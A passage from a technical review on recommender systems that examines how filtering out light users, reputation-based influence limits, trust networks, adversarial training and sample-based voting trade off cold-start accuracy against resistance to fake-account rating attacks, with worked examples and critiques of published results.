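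| BPR | 0.0628 | 0.0509 | 0.0364 |
| Mult-VAE | 0.0102 | 0.0087 | 0.0087 |
| Nearest neighbours, similar users | 0.0018 | 0.0018 | 0.0025 |

Raising the minimum from 5 to 20 cut the scores of the first three by 42–83%. When Winter tested on filtered data instead, BPR scored 17% higher with a minimum of 20 than with no filtering. So the same filtering can look helpful or harmful depending on which users are in the test data.

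The experiment has several weaknesses. It has no score for a model trained on unfiltered data and tested in the same way, and it does not report results for light and heavy users separately. The nearest-neighbour scores are so close to zero that we can learn little from them. SimpleX scored about 14 times as high on the unfiltered tests as on the filtered ones, which is difficult to explain if the unfiltered tests included more users whose choices are hard to predict. The user and product counts for the two Amazon datasets also look swapped. If they are, the threshold may have removed products instead of customers from those datasets.

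Sachdeva and colleagues tested 16 ways of shrinking the training data while leaving the test sets unchanged. One was to remove the least active users until a chosen share of the interactions remained, between 80% and 1%. They trained up to seven recommenders on the remaining data and checked whether they finished in the same order as with the full data, using a score of 1 for the same order, 0 for no relationship and −1 for the reverse. Over six datasets, removing the least active users scored 0.19, the lowest of the 16 methods. Removing users at random until the same number of interactions remained scored 0.43.

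An operator who compares recommenders on heavy users' data may therefore choose the wrong one for the whole site. But light users have few ratings each, so removing a given number of their interactions removes many more people than removing the same number at random. More of the test users then have no learned vector, which may explain part of the difference. The order also does not always change, as Beel and Brunel's six recommenders ranked the same with and without light users.

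### Whose accuracy improves

Tran and Cui (2026), in *Efficient Content-based Recommendation Model Training via Noise-aware Coreset Selection*, recovered 93% to 95% of full performance using 1% of the training data. Their method chooses examples that represent the whole dataset, rather than keeping only the most active users, and corrects labels that look wrong. It works with models that use descriptions of users and items, and these models depend less on each person's history. However, *DIET* (2026) notes that in deep learning, selecting representative examples often works little better than choosing them at random.

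Removing bad data can also help users with few interactions. *Denoising Implicit Feedback for Recommendation* (2020) ignored or down-weighted, during training, individual interactions that looked like noise. Accuracy improved in all four groups of users, sorted by activity, including the least active. Because the method filters interactions and keeps every user, this result is stronger evidence for cleaning the data than for requiring a minimum number of ratings.

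Average accuracy can hide losses for light users. *Operationalizing the Legal Principle of Data Minimization for Personalization* (2020) separates two goals for a system that uses less data: keeping recommendations as good on average and keeping them as good for each user. Suppose training only on MovieLens users with at least 20 ratings lowers the average error by 0.01 stars for heavy users and raises it by 0.10 for light ones. By Beel and Brunel's figures, light users are 42% of users but supply only 5% of the ratings. The error would therefore fall by 0.0045 stars when averaged over all ratings, but rise by 0.036 stars when averaged over users.

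The evidence therefore supports the claim that leaving cold-start users out of training can harm particular users and items, but it does not show that a recommender must train on them to work. An operator who cares mainly about regular customers could leave newcomers out, compute their vectors afterwards and still get good average scores. If computing power is limited, Beel considers training on filtered data acceptable, provided that the tests use unfiltered data. None of these experiments added fake accounts, so they do not show whether a threshold would protect a recommender enough to justify the harm to those users and items.

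## Limiting what a newcomer's ratings can change

A site can also keep new accounts in its data but give their ratings very little weight at first, and more as the ratings prove useful. An attacker can still open any number of accounts, but each one has to improve some predictions before it can do much harm to other predictions. *The influence limiter* (Resnick and Sami, 2007) turned this idea into an algorithm with a provable limit on damage. Resnick and Sami borrowed the idea from prediction markets, where traders profit only if they move the market's forecast toward what happens.

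### How the influence limiter works

The algorithm protects each recipient of recommendations separately. For each recipient, it gives every rater a reputation that depends on whether the rater's earlier ratings improved the predictions for that recipient.

Put ratings on a scale from 0 (one star) to 1 (five stars), and measure error as the squared difference between a prediction and Ana's own rating. The rule then has three steps:

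1. Every rater starts with the reputation $R=c/n$, where $n$ is the number of fake accounts the operator wants to withstand and $c$ is the total damage to Ana's predictions that the operator will accept.
2. When someone rates a film, the recommender works out what it would now predict for Ana. If the old prediction is $p$ and the new one would be $q$, the prediction moves only to $p'=p+w(q-p)$, where $w$ is the rater's reputation or 1, whichever is smaller.
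3. When Ana rates the film herself, giving it $y$, the rater's reputation changes to

$$R+w\left[(y-p)^2-(y-q)^2\right]$$

A user therefore gains reputation when their rating moves the prediction toward Ana's opinion and loses it when their rating moves the prediction away. They gain no reputation for agreeing with a prediction that is already right.

Reputation never falls below zero, because the bracket is at least −1 and $w$ is at most $R$. Squared error is also convex, which means that a partial move does no more than its share of the harm of a full move:

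$$(y-p')^2\le(1-w)(y-p)^2+w(y-q)^2$$

So whenever a rating increases the error, the rater loses at least that much reputation. An account that starts with a reputation of $c/n$ can add at most $c/n$ more error than it removes, so $n$ such accounts together can add at most a net $c$. In *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (2008), Resnick and Sami call a recommender $(n,c)$-robust if an attacker with up to $n$ accounts can do at most $c$ of immediate damage, summed over all items.

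Fake accounts gain nothing by working together, because if one makes a prediction worse so that another can correct it, the second gains no more than the first lost. The limit also holds when fake raters outnumber genuine ones, a situation in which the median fails.

### An attack with 1,000 fake accounts

Suppose the operator wants to limit the total damage from 1,000 fake accounts to 1. This equals one prediction that is wrong by the full four stars, or 16 that are wrong by one star. Each account then starts with a reputation of 0.001.

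The system correctly predicts that Ana would give a certain film one star. All 1,000 accounts then give it five. In the worst case, no genuine user rates the film, and the ordinary recommender would jump to five stars after any one of these ratings. Each account then moves the prediction 0.1% of the remaining distance to five stars, and together they raise it to 3.53. When Ana gives the film one star, the accounts lose 83% of their combined reputation. They can then raise the prediction for a second film of the same kind only to 1.62 stars, and for a third by less than 0.01. The total damage is about 0.42, well within the limit.

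The accounts lose reputation only after Ana rates a film they attacked, so under the rule above they could push a hundred films to 3.53 stars before she had rated any of them. To prevent this, the limiter would have to reserve reputation for each rating that Ana has not yet confirmed or contradicted.

The damage limit also applies to each recipient separately. On a site with 10,000 users, the same 1,000 accounts could do up to 1 unit of damage to each user's predictions, so an operator might prefer a much lower limit.

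### What honest raters lose

Honest newcomers start with the same tiny reputation. Suppose each of a newcomer's ratings would, at full weight, move Ana's prediction from the middle of the scale to the correct end. That change would reduce the squared error by 0.25, so the newcomer's reputation grows by a quarter with each rating. After ten such ratings, it is only 0.009. The table shows how many of these ratings the newcomer needs to reach full weight under different damage limits, along with the effect of the first attack in the example above.

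| Damage limit for 1,000 fakes | Starting reputation | Prediction after the first attack | Useful ratings needed for full weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 3.53 stars | 31 |
| 0.1 | 0.0001 | 1.38 stars | 42 |
| 0.01 | 0.00001 | 1.04 stars | 52 |

If the permitted damage is cut to a tenth, an honest rater needs only about ten more ratings to reach full weight, because reputation grows exponentially. With a starting reputation of 0.001, the limiter holds back about 6.2 units of error reduction before this rater reaches full weight. If the predictions started closer to Ana's opinion, so that fully correcting each one removed only 0.1 of squared error, the rater would need 73 ratings, but the limiter would hold back a similar total of about 5.7. Resnick and Sami proved in 2007 that the loss from each honest rater is at most of the order of $\log(n/c)$. Here $n/c$ is 1,000, and its natural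 logarithm is 6.9.

Resnick and Sami (2008), in *The information cost of manipulation-resistance in recommender systems*, then proved that other methods cannot avoid this loss of information. In the worst case, any $(n,c)$-robust algorithm must discard information of the order of $\log(n/c)$ from each genuine rater, or about $\log n$ for a fixed damage limit $c$. The discarded information is the extra prediction error from limiting an honest rater's influence, summed over all the items that person rates.

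The proof uses fake accounts that rate at random. If each rating is either "like" or "dislike", a random guesser has one chance in 1,024 of agreeing with Ana about ten films in a row, so about one in 1,000 guessers will do so. That account's next rating is still no better than chance, so a robust system cannot yet give it much weight. But the system cannot distinguish it from a genuine rater who has also agreed with Ana ten times, so it has to limit that person's influence too. A genuine rater who agrees with Ana only 80% of the time typically needs about 36 ratings before the odds against lucky guessing reach 1,000 to 1.

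If the number of fake accounts, $n$, has no limit, a robust system must ignore genuine raters completely. An operator therefore has to make accounts hard enough to create that $n$ has a maximum. A rough estimate of that maximum is enough because, with a damage limit of 1, preparing for a million fake accounts instead of 1,000 only doubles the loss.

The theorem describes the worst case, and its lower bound still differs from what the limiter achieves by a constant factor. Both results also cover only immediate damage. A fake rating can distort later predictions by changing which users the recommender treats as similar to Ana. Resnick and Sami leave that kind of attack to future work, but they consider it a more serious threat in recommenders than in markets because an attacker who knows the algorithm can easily work out the later effects.

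### Why sparse data makes the cost harder to recover

Thirty-one useful ratings are hard to accumulate, because a rating counts only if Ana later rates the same film. If people chose films at random, two average users of MovieLens-100K would have about seven in common. On Amazon Instant Video, fewer than one pair in 100 would share even one title. Real users share more because they favour popular titles, but most raters on a site like Amazon Instant Video would still never earn full weight with Ana. Many have rated too few titles to do so even if she rated all of them.

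Ana has a similar problem if she is new. No rater has earned a reputation with her yet, so her predictions stay close to the starting guess. Yan and Van Roy's bound also improves as the recipient's history grows, but the limiter needs a history from each rater as well.

When only newcomers have rated an item, its predicted rating barely moves from the starting guess. Suppose 20 honest newcomers, each with a reputation of 0.001, give five stars to a film with a starting guess of 3. Even if the ordinary recommender would predict five stars after any one of these ratings, the limiter allows a rise to only 3.04. One rater with a reputation of 0.5 would raise it to 4. For this film, the limiter is hardly better than an activity threshold, which would discard the newcomers' ratings altogether, because the 20 ratings together carry only 2% of full weight.

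Pooling feedback is one way to reduce the drawback. Resnick and Sami allow "Ana" to be a group of people who all receive the same recommendations. A newcomer can then earn reputation whenever anyone in the group rates a film the newcomer has already rated, but the recommendations become less personal. Resnick and Sami list safe ways of combining evidence from several recipients as an open problem.

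*Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems* (Christiano, 2016) describes a system that approaches the best possible behaviour after a constant number of interactions per user, even if a large majority of users are malicious. In the version for collaborative filtering, any set of honest users does nearly as well as if they had picked out the best items in advance and used only those. This guarantee covers the group's overall gain, not how soon a particular newcomer's opinion will carry weight with Ana.

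### Asking users whom they trust

A new user has rated few items but may already know whose opinions are worth following. Massa and Avesani (2007), in *Trust-aware Recommender Systems*, proposed using this knowledge to address both cold start and fake profiles. Their data came from Epinions, a consumer review site where users could list reviewers whose reviews they found valuable.

One method keeps the nearest-neighbour prediction formula but replaces the similarity between two users with a trust score. An algorithm called MoleTrust starts with the people a user has listed as trusted and can then follow those people's own lists, up to a chosen number of steps. A user who has listed one person can therefore get predictions from that person's ratings, even if the two have rated none of the same items.

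The data covered 49,290 users, 139,738 items and 664,824 ratings, so about 99.99% of possible ratings were missing. More than half of the users had fewer than five ratings. Massa and Avesani hid each rating in turn and tried to predict it. Each cell below gives the average error in stars, followed by the share of hidden ratings the method could predict.

| Ratings tested | Similar users | Directly trusted users | Trust up to two steps | Plain average of all raters |
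|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.84 (51%) | 0.83 (28%) | 0.85 (60%) | 0.82 (88%) |
| By users with 1–4 ratings | 1.09 (3%) | 0.67 (11%) | 0.83 (25%) | 0.86 (93%) |
| Of items with under 5 ratings | 0.82 (12%) | 0.73 (8%) | 0.81 (24%) | 0.83 (55%) |

For users with one to four ratings, direct trust gave more accurate predictions than similarity and produced at least one prediction for 17% of these users, compared with 3% for similarity. The errors are not strictly comparable, though, because each method was scored only on the ratings it could predict, and the 11% of ratings that direct trust could predict may have been easier than the rest. The plain average did well partly because 45% of all ratings on Epinions were five stars.

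Massa's *Trust-aware Bootstrapping of Recommender Systems* found that asking new users to name a few people they trust works much better than asking them to rate a few items. This helps newcomers receive recommendations but doesn't give them influence, because a new reviewer whom nobody has listed as trusted has no weight.

The evidence on attacks is weaker. Massa and Avesani argue that fake accounts will have no effect on people who do not trust them, directly or through others, but their experiments measured only the accuracy and number of predictions and did not include any attacks. Following trust further gives an attacker more ways to influence a user's predictions. The average Epinions user had listed about 10 people, but could reach about 400 in two steps and about 4,400 in three. If one of those 10 people lists a fake account, its owner can use it to list any number of others, and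 with a limit of three steps, all of them will count.

Some defences instead use the structure of the whole network. A large group of fake accounts with few links to honest users stands out, so these methods can limit the number of fakes admitted to about the number of such links. Yu, Shi and colleagues (2009), in *DSybil*, show why this is not enough for recommenders. Suppose a site has 100,000 users with 10 links each, and an attacker takes over 100 of them. Their 1,000 links are enough to admit about 1,000 fakes. If 1% of honest users vote on an item, there are about as many fakes as honest voters. Schoenebeck, Snook and Yu (2016), in *Sybil Detection Using Latent Network Structure*, add that such defences usually assume links to honest users are hard to get, and that these defences miss a simple class of attacks.

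### Learning trust from votes

Yu and colleagues designed DSybil for sites such as Digg, where users voted for news stories they found interesting and each story is either good or bad for a particular reader. DSybil does not use declared trust. Its name refers to sybil attacks, in which one person controls many identities.

Every account starts with zero trust from Ana's point of view. If the voters for a story have a combined trust of at least 1, the system can recommend it. If no story reaches that threshold, the system recommends one at random. What happens next depends on Ana's opinion:

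- If the story was good and below the threshold, its zero-trust voters share 0.5 units of trust equally. The system then doubles the trust of everyone who voted for it.
- If it was bad, the system halves the trust of everyone who voted for it.
- If it was good but had already reached the threshold, nobody's trust changes.

The last rule stops fake accounts from earning trust by voting for stories that would have been recommended anyway. It can also keep honest voters from earning trust, because an attacker can add votes to a good story until it passes the threshold.

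Suppose ten newcomers vote for a good story that Ana happens to read. Each gets a trust of 0.1, and any one of them could pass the threshold alone after four more useful votes. If 10,000 fake accounts had also voted for the same story, each newcomer would have received about 0.0001 and would need 14 more useful votes. Multiplying the number of voters by a thousand therefore adds only ten to the number of useful votes an honest newcomer needs.

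This is why Ana reads, in expectation, at most on the order of $D\log M$ bad stories, where $M$ is the largest number of fake votes on any story and $D$ is the smallest number of like-minded honest users whose votes together cover a large share of the good stories. Yu and colleagues proved that no algorithm can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor in their setting.

The guarantee depends on $D$ being small, as it was on Digg. In a year of data, with 496,622 users and 36,103 stories, fewer than five like-minded users covered 60% of the stories, even if only one user in 100 shared Ana's taste. If everyone had voted equally often, covering that many stories would have taken about 240 like-minded users. The number was so much lower because a few users voted very often, though removing the 100 most active voters left $D$ at around five.

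Yu and colleagues then calculated the damage from the worst possible attack. They assumed Ana read 20 stories a day from a pool in which half were bad. With 10 billion fake votes on each story, and an average of 1,239 honest ones, about 12% of the stories she read would be bad. This fell to 6% if she had used the system for a day before the attack, and to 4% if she had used it for a month. Without an attack, the figure in their simulation was 1.3%. The dataset recorded no negative votes, so they treated all the real stories as good and invented the bad ones.

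These results are for a heavy reader. Ana reads about 7,200 stories in the year, so 12% is about 870 bad ones. The guarantee limits the total number of bad recommendations, so it gives no useful protection to someone who reads ten stories and leaves. If people vote on random stories, doubling the number of people barely changes this limit, but it falls by roughly half if each person casts twice as many votes.

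DSybil can still recommend stories without trusted voters, because it picks at random when no story passes the threshold. As a result, Ana reads some bad stories. Bad recommendations would be harder to accept on a site where each choice means buying a product.

### Aged, bribed and purchased accounts

An attacker can also use accounts that already have a reputation, by behaving honestly for months, buying an established account, or paying a real customer.

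A trial period does not stop an attacker who behaves honestly first, as many Yelp fraudsters did. Yu and colleagues add that other users never benefit from the good votes cast during the trial, because the site does not use them.

Account age has a similar weakness, because someone can buy old accounts, but it can help when combined with other qualities. *Is Trust Robust?* examines systems that score profiles by how well they predict other users' ratings, which lets fake profiles raise one another's scores. Calculating the scores only from profiles chosen for qualities such as age, diversity and reliability cut the fake profiles' effect on predicted ratings by up to 75%.

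With the influence limiter, an attacker who builds up an account has to improve Ana's predictions first, and the later damage can exceed that improvement by at most $c/n$. Yu and colleagues object that an attacker can earn credit easily by voting first for items that many honest users would soon have supported. Those votes improve Ana's predictions at that moment, but she would soon have had nearly the same predictions without them.

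Purchased accounts are a bigger problem. Fifty accounts with a reputation of 1 could do up to 50 units of damage to Ana's predictions, compared with 1 unit for 1,000 new accounts in the earlier example. The limit on net damage still holds over each account's lifetime, but it does little to help Ana, who would have had the earlier good ratings anyway. Reputation is specific to each recipient, which limits the buyer, because an account that is influential with Ana may have no weight with most other people.

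Yu and colleagues count bribed and stolen accounts as fake, so their worst-case results already include them. Each honest supporter who changes sides usually adds only one to $M$, which hardly affects the logarithm. Losing one of the few voters who cover most of the good stories would do more harm, because it could raise $D$. A single account's trust also stays below 2, so on its own it can push only one bad story past the threshold before its trust is halved to less than 1.

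Yu and colleagues propose making every account solve a computing puzzle each week to keep its right to vote, to stop attackers from stockpiling accounts. They would require the puzzle only when a story attracts an extreme number of votes, such as a billion. If each puzzle takes one minute, an attacker would need about a million hijacked computers to cast 10 billion votes on one story. An attacker who needs only 50 accounts to promote an obscure product would not trigger the requirement.

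## Training on everyone while resisting fake ratings

Limiting raters' influence by reputation only helps once they have a track record. Other methods train on every profile, new or old, and change either how the model learns or the data it learns from.

### How adversarial training works

Fake ratings do damage by moving the embeddings. Adversarial training prepares for this by moving them on purpose during training, in whatever direction hurts the predictions most, and then adjusting the model so that its predictions survive. Researchers usually combine it with the ranking method BPR. For user $u$, chosen item $i$ and unchosen item $j$, the BPR loss is

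$$-\ln\sigma(x),\qquad x=p_u^\top(q_i-q_j),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The loss is close to zero when the chosen item scores far above the other one, and it grows when the order is wrong. Let $\Theta$ stand for all the user and item vectors and $\mathcal L(\Theta)$ for the total loss. Adversarial training minimises

$$\mathcal L(\Theta)+\alpha\,\mathcal L(\Theta+\Delta),\qquad \Delta=\arg\max_{\|\Delta\|\le\varepsilon}\mathcal L(\Theta+\Delta)$$

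The perturbation $\Delta$ is the worst change of size $\varepsilon$ or less, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the second term. Finding the exact worst change is hard, so in practice each training step moves the vectors by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest.

Suppose $p_u=(2,0)$ and $q_i-q_j=(0.6,0.8)$, so $x=1.2$ and the loss is 0.26. The worst change of size 0.5 to the user's vector is $(-0.3,-0.4)$, which lowers $x$ to 0.7 and raises the loss to 0.40. A random change of the same size is as likely to raise $x$ as to lower it. *Towards Robust Recommendation* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2018 experiment consistent with this, in which worst-case changes harmed matrix factorisation more than random noise did.

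*Understanding the Effects of Adversarial Personalized Ranking Optimization Method on Recommendation Quality* (Anelli, Deldjoo and colleagues, 2021) reports that worst-case changes in that experiment cut nDCG by 26.3% in an ordinary model but by only 2.9% after adversarial training. The training also made recommendations about 11% more accurate when there was no attack.

These results concern changes to the vectors, and the method does not guarantee that a model can withstand any particular number of fake accounts. In the earlier example with one number per vector, five fake ratings raised the prediction by 0.02 stars for an item with 500 genuine ratings and by 0.91 stars for an item with five. A perturbation of 0.1 would prepare the model for the first change but not the second. Adversarial training that uses the same $\varepsilon$ for every vector is therefore likely to protect rarely rated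 items least.

### Choosing a size for each user

A single $\varepsilon$ also suits some users better than others. *Improving the Shortest Plank* trained two recommenders on Gowalla data containing fake accounts and checked ten times during training which users had a target item in their top 50. Most users never had one, and almost none had one at every check. For most of the affected users, target items entered and left the top 50 as training went on.

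A large perturbation therefore trains the system to protect everyone from an attack that will miss most of them, and it can make their recommendations worse. A small one leaves the exposed users unprotected. In the researchers' example of two users, the attack could reach only one. At $\varepsilon=0.2$, that user had too little protection, while the other kept good recommendations. At $\varepsilon=0.7$, the attack failed, but the other user's recommendations got worse.

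They also found that attacks more often affected users with a low training loss, meaning that the model fitted their choices closely. Fake profiles create a false link between the target and the ordinary items that real users like. A model that has learned a user's tastes in detail is also more likely to learn this false link.

Their method, vulnerability-aware adversarial training (VAT), is meant to give these well-fitted users larger perturbations. If $L_u$ is a user's loss and $\bar L$ is the average, the printed formula for the size is

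$$\varepsilon_u=\rho\,\sigma\!\left(\Big(\frac{L_u-\bar L}{\bar L}\Big)^{-1}\right)$$

where $\rho$ sets the overall scale. This does not match the description. A user with half the average loss would get $\sigma(-2)$, or 0.12 times $\rho$, while one with twice the average loss would get $\sigma(1)$, or 0.73 times $\rho$. Either the formula contains a misprint, or the experiments tested something different from what the researchers describe.

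The researchers tested VAT on Gowalla, Yelp and MIND with matrix factorisation and LightGCN, a graph-based model. They added fake users equal to 1% of the genuine ones to promote five items that had been in nobody's top 50. VAT reduced the targets' top-50 hit ratio by an average of 21.5% compared with the best rival defence in each test. A rival did better in two of the 22 tests, which the average counts as zero. Counting them as losses would lower the average to about 18%. The published figures imply an average reduction of about half compared with no defence.

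The attacks were weak even without a defence. The most successful one put the average target in the top 50 for only 1.8% of users.

VAT also improved accuracy, measured by the share of a user's held-back choices that appeared in the top 20 recommendations. With matrix factorisation, it raised this share by an average of 12.4% across tests with and without attacks. Without an attack, the gains were 18% on Gowalla, 9% on Yelp and 5% on MIND. Adversarial training with a single perturbation size achieved 15%, 9% and 1%, so choosing sizes individually added little on the first two datasets.

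These results do not show how VAT affects new users. The researchers removed users and items with fewer than ten interactions, and the remaining users averaged between 34 and 146 interactions, depending on the dataset. The researchers also did not break down the results by length of user history.

### Does a close fit mean a long history?

How closely a model fits a user depends on the penalty as well as the user's history, so the finding about well-fitted users need not conflict with the idea that fake ratings more easily mislead predictions for users with short histories. The table uses the earlier example of a user who rates every film two stars above expectation, in the model with one number per vector. The last column shows how much the user's predicted rating changes when fake ratings shift an item's number by 0.5.

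| Penalty | Ratings | User's number | Error on own ratings (stars) | Change in prediction (stars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| λ = 1 | 20 | 1.90 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| λ = 0.01 | 1 | 1.98 | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| λ = 0.01 | 20 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

In all four cases, users are more exposed when the model fits their ratings more closely. With the stronger penalty, the model closely fits only the user with the longer history. With the weaker penalty, it fits even the newcomer's single rating almost perfectly, so the newcomer is just as exposed.

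The finding is also compatible with rarely rated items being vulnerable. The main tests promoted items that almost nobody saw, and closeness of fit helped predict which users those items would reach. Researchers would have to sort users by both fit and number of ratings to find out whether short rating histories add to the risk.

### Matching the perturbation to the user's vector

In image recognition, adversarial training often makes a model less accurate on ordinary data. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Robust Recommendation*, tried to explain why it makes recommenders more accurate. They analysed a simplified system with a single item, which each user either likes ($r=1$) or dislikes ($r=-1$). The system predicts a like if the inner product of the user's vector $p$ and the item's vector $q$ is positive, and its loss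 for each user is $-r\,p^\top q$.

Working through one training step shows where the benefit comes from. The worst change to the item's vector, from this user's point of view, is $-\varepsilon r\,p/\|p\|$. If $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, the user's new vector is

$$p'=\Big(1-\frac{\eta\alpha\varepsilon}{\|p\|}\Big)p+\eta(1+\alpha)\,r\,q$$

The first term shrinks the old vector, and the second moves the vector toward the item if the user liked the item and away if not. The user's actual opinion therefore counts for more relative to the model's earlier estimate. If $\varepsilon$ were larger than $\|p\|/(\eta\alpha)$, the first term would reverse the old vector instead of shrinking it, so each user has a maximum safe perturbation, which is larger for users with longer vectors.

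Zhang and colleagues proved that another round of adversarial training leaves a lower chance of a wrong prediction than another round of ordinary training if $\varepsilon$ stays below this kind of limit and individual tastes vary little around the average. This holds with or without fake users. Below the limit, larger perturbations also improve the upper and lower bounds on how much each round reduces the error.

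Part of the advantage comes from taking larger steps. With $\varepsilon=0$, the formula describes ordinary training with a learning rate $1+\alpha$ times as high. The simplified system also has no empty cells, because every user has rated the item. The theorems compare two ways of training but don't show that either gives a low error, so the error could still be high for an item with more fake raters than genuine ones.

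Based on this analysis, Zhang and colleagues proposed PamaCF, which sets the size of each user's perturbation from the length of their vector:

$$\varepsilon_u=\rho\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{\|p_u\|-\overline{\|p\|}}{\overline{\|p\|}}\right)$$

where $\overline{\|p\|}$ is the average length. A user with a vector of average length gets $0.5\rho$, and one with a vector twice as long gets $0.73\rho$. Newcomers often have short vectors, because the penalty holds them close to zero, so they get smaller perturbations. These may still be large for them. If a newcomer's vector is a tenth of the average length, the theoretical limit is also a tenth of the average user's, but the formula gives $0.29\rho$, or 58% of what the average user gets.

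The next table compares the methods using matrix factorisation. It shows the percentage of users whose top 50 contained the average target. Huang and colleagues designed the last attack in each group.

| Dataset and attack | No defence | One size for all | VAT | PamaCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowalla, random fillers | 0.148 | 0.201 | 0.121 | 0.070 |
| Gowalla, popular fillers | 0.120 | 0.184 | 0.101 | 0.064 |
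| Gowalla, Huang and colleagues | 0.201 | 0.034 | 0.028 | 0.021 |
| Yelp, random fillers | 0.035 | 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Yelp, popular fillers | 0.073 | 0.057 | 0.040 | 0.028 |
| Yelp, Huang and colleagues | 0.223 | 0.185 | 0.142 | 0.135 |
| MIND, random fillers | 0.032 | 0.083 | 0.026 | 0.012 |
| MIND, popular fillers | 0.169 | 0.068 | 0.032 | 0.016 |
| MIND, Huang and colleagues | 0.023 | 0.008 | 0.002 | 0.000 |

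PamaCF did at least as well as VAT in every row. The two papers report the same results without a defence, so the comparison should be fair. Using one perturbation size for everyone made three of these nine attacks more successful. *Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Free* (2023) proposes another training method, partly because searching for the worst perturbation is slow. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the method made recommendations more accurate but also made all four attacks on Gowalla more successful than they were without a defence.

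Zhang and colleagues give two different figures for PamaCF's average reduction in the hit ratio relative to the best competing method, 44.92% and 49.92%. The figures in their results table average 48.9%. The competing methods did not include VAT. PamaCF improved accuracy by 13.8% on average, slightly more than VAT did.

### The cost to obscure items

A defence can also keep an obscure target off people's lists by recommending fewer obscure items of any kind. Anelli and colleagues found that adversarial training reduces recommendations of long-tail items, defined here as the least popular 80%. They compared ordinary BPR with the adversarial version, using a single perturbation size, on MovieLens-100K and a sparser set of Amazon ratings.

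| Measure (top 50) | MovieLens, ordinary | MovieLens, adversarial | Amazon, ordinary | Amazon, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back choices found | 38.7% | 39.7% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| Long-tail share of recommendations | 28.9% | 28.4% | 35.4% | 28.3% |
| Catalogue recommended to anyone | 71.2% | 71.2% | 99.4% | 90.6% |

In the Amazon dataset, about 220 of the 2,549 products disappeared from everyone's recommendation lists, while average accuracy rose slightly. Hardly anything changed in the MovieLens dataset. Anelli and colleagues suggest that differences in the data may explain this, but two datasets are too few to show that sparsity is the reason.

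For each training example, BPR draws the chosen item from the recorded ratings, where popular items are common, and the unchosen item at random from the catalogue. The most popular fifth of the Amazon products had 57% of the ratings. In 100 training examples, BPR therefore raises scores in this group about 57 times and lowers them about 20 times. For all the other products combined, it raises scores about 43 times and lowers them about 80 times.

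Ordinary training limits this imbalance because each adjustment shrinks once the model ranks a pair correctly. After a few rounds on the Amazon data, more than 85% of the examples had almost no effect. Adversarial training keeps disturbing the vectors, so the adjustments stay large and popular items continue to gain.

This makes the results for VAT and PamaCF harder to interpret, because the attacks in their main tests promoted unpopular items. Some of the apparent protection may come from ranking genuine unpopular items lower along with the targets. That is unlikely to explain all of the protection, because VAT also beat the best rival defence on Gowalla when the targets were popular.

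### A guarantee from voting

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *PORE*, designed a method that does guarantee protection against a stated number of fake accounts. It works with any recommender:

1. Draw a random sample of $s$ users and train a recommender on their ratings alone.
2. Record its top recommendation for each user in the sample as a vote.
3. Repeat this many times, and recommend to each user the ten items with the most votes.

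If there are few fake accounts, many samples contain none. On MovieLens-100K, with 943 genuine users and samples of 200, a single fake account is absent from 79% of the samples. With five fake accounts, 30% of the samples contain none, and with ten, 9%.

For each user, the method calculates a number $r$ and guarantees that at least $r$ of the ten items recommended without an attack will still be recommended after any attack by up to $e$ fake accounts. This holds even if the attacker knows the algorithm and every genuine rating, and each fake account rates the whole catalogue. When the method estimates vote shares from a limited number of samples, the guarantees hold for all users at once with 99.9% confidence at the default setting.

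Let $n$ be the number of genuine users. A given user appears in a share $s/n$ of the samples, so this is the most that all the items' vote shares for that user can add up to. The theorem allows for extra votes from the attacker of

$$\delta=\frac{s}{n+e}\cdot\frac{\binom{n+e}{s}}{\binom{n}{s}}-\frac{s}{n}$$

To leave fewer than $r$ of the original items on a list of $N$, the attacker has to lift $N-r+1$ other items above the original item with the $r$-th most votes. The extra votes have to cover all of them. In simplified form, $r$ items are therefore safe if

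$$p_{(r)}>\frac{P+\delta}{N-r+1}$$

where $p_{(r)}$ is the vote share of that $r$-th item and $P$ is the combined share of the $N-r+1$ strongest items from outside the original list.

This formula gives an upper limit on the guarantee. The table shows the most items out of ten that the guarantee could protect on MovieLens-100K if a user's votes were spread in the most favourable way.

| Fake accounts | Samples of 200 users | Samples of 100 users |
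|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 9 |
| 2 | 6 | 8 |
| 5 | 3 | 6 |
| 10 | 1 | 3 |
| 20 | 0 | 1 |

Real users' votes are more scattered, so the actual guarantees are weaker. Jia and colleagues expect stronger guarantees to be possible if the operator limits how many items each account can rate.

Voting caused little or no loss of accuracy when there was no attack. With samples of 300 users on MovieLens-100K, the share of the top ten that users had chosen rose from 33.1% to 33.3% for a recommender based on similar items, and from 35.0% to 35.2% for BPR. On MovieLens-1M, it fell from 27.0% to 26.3% for the item-based recommender and rose from 32.4% to 36.3% for BPR. However, with samples of 300 on MovieLens-100K, the theorem cannot guarantee any protection against more than six fake accounts.

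The guarantee covers attempts to make recommendations worse in general, not attempts to promote one product. *IndirectAD* raised the exposure of target items on MovieLens-1M with three fake accounts. With the default samples of 500 users on that dataset, the theorem could protect at most eight of the ten items on the list against three accounts. That leaves at least two places open, and a seller needs only one. Jia and colleagues leave limits on promotion to future work. Their calculation of $r$ also needs a clean table of ratings, which an operator already under attack may not have.

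### What sampling does to sparse data

Sampling whole users keeps each sampled user's history intact and, on average, leaves the percentage of empty cells unchanged. But it reduces the number of ratings per item, which matters more. In samples of 200 users from MovieLens-100K, the average film has about 13 ratings instead of 59, and a film with five ratings in the full dataset is missing from 30% of the samples. In samples of 500 from the 6,040 users of MovieLens-1M, such a film is missing from 65% of them. If an operator sampled a fifth of the users of Amazon Instant Video, the average title would have about one rating.

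A recommender that learns only from ratings cannot usefully vote for an item nobody in its sample has rated. Obscure items therefore get fewer votes, even when the user would like them. Smaller samples strengthen the guarantee but make this problem worse.

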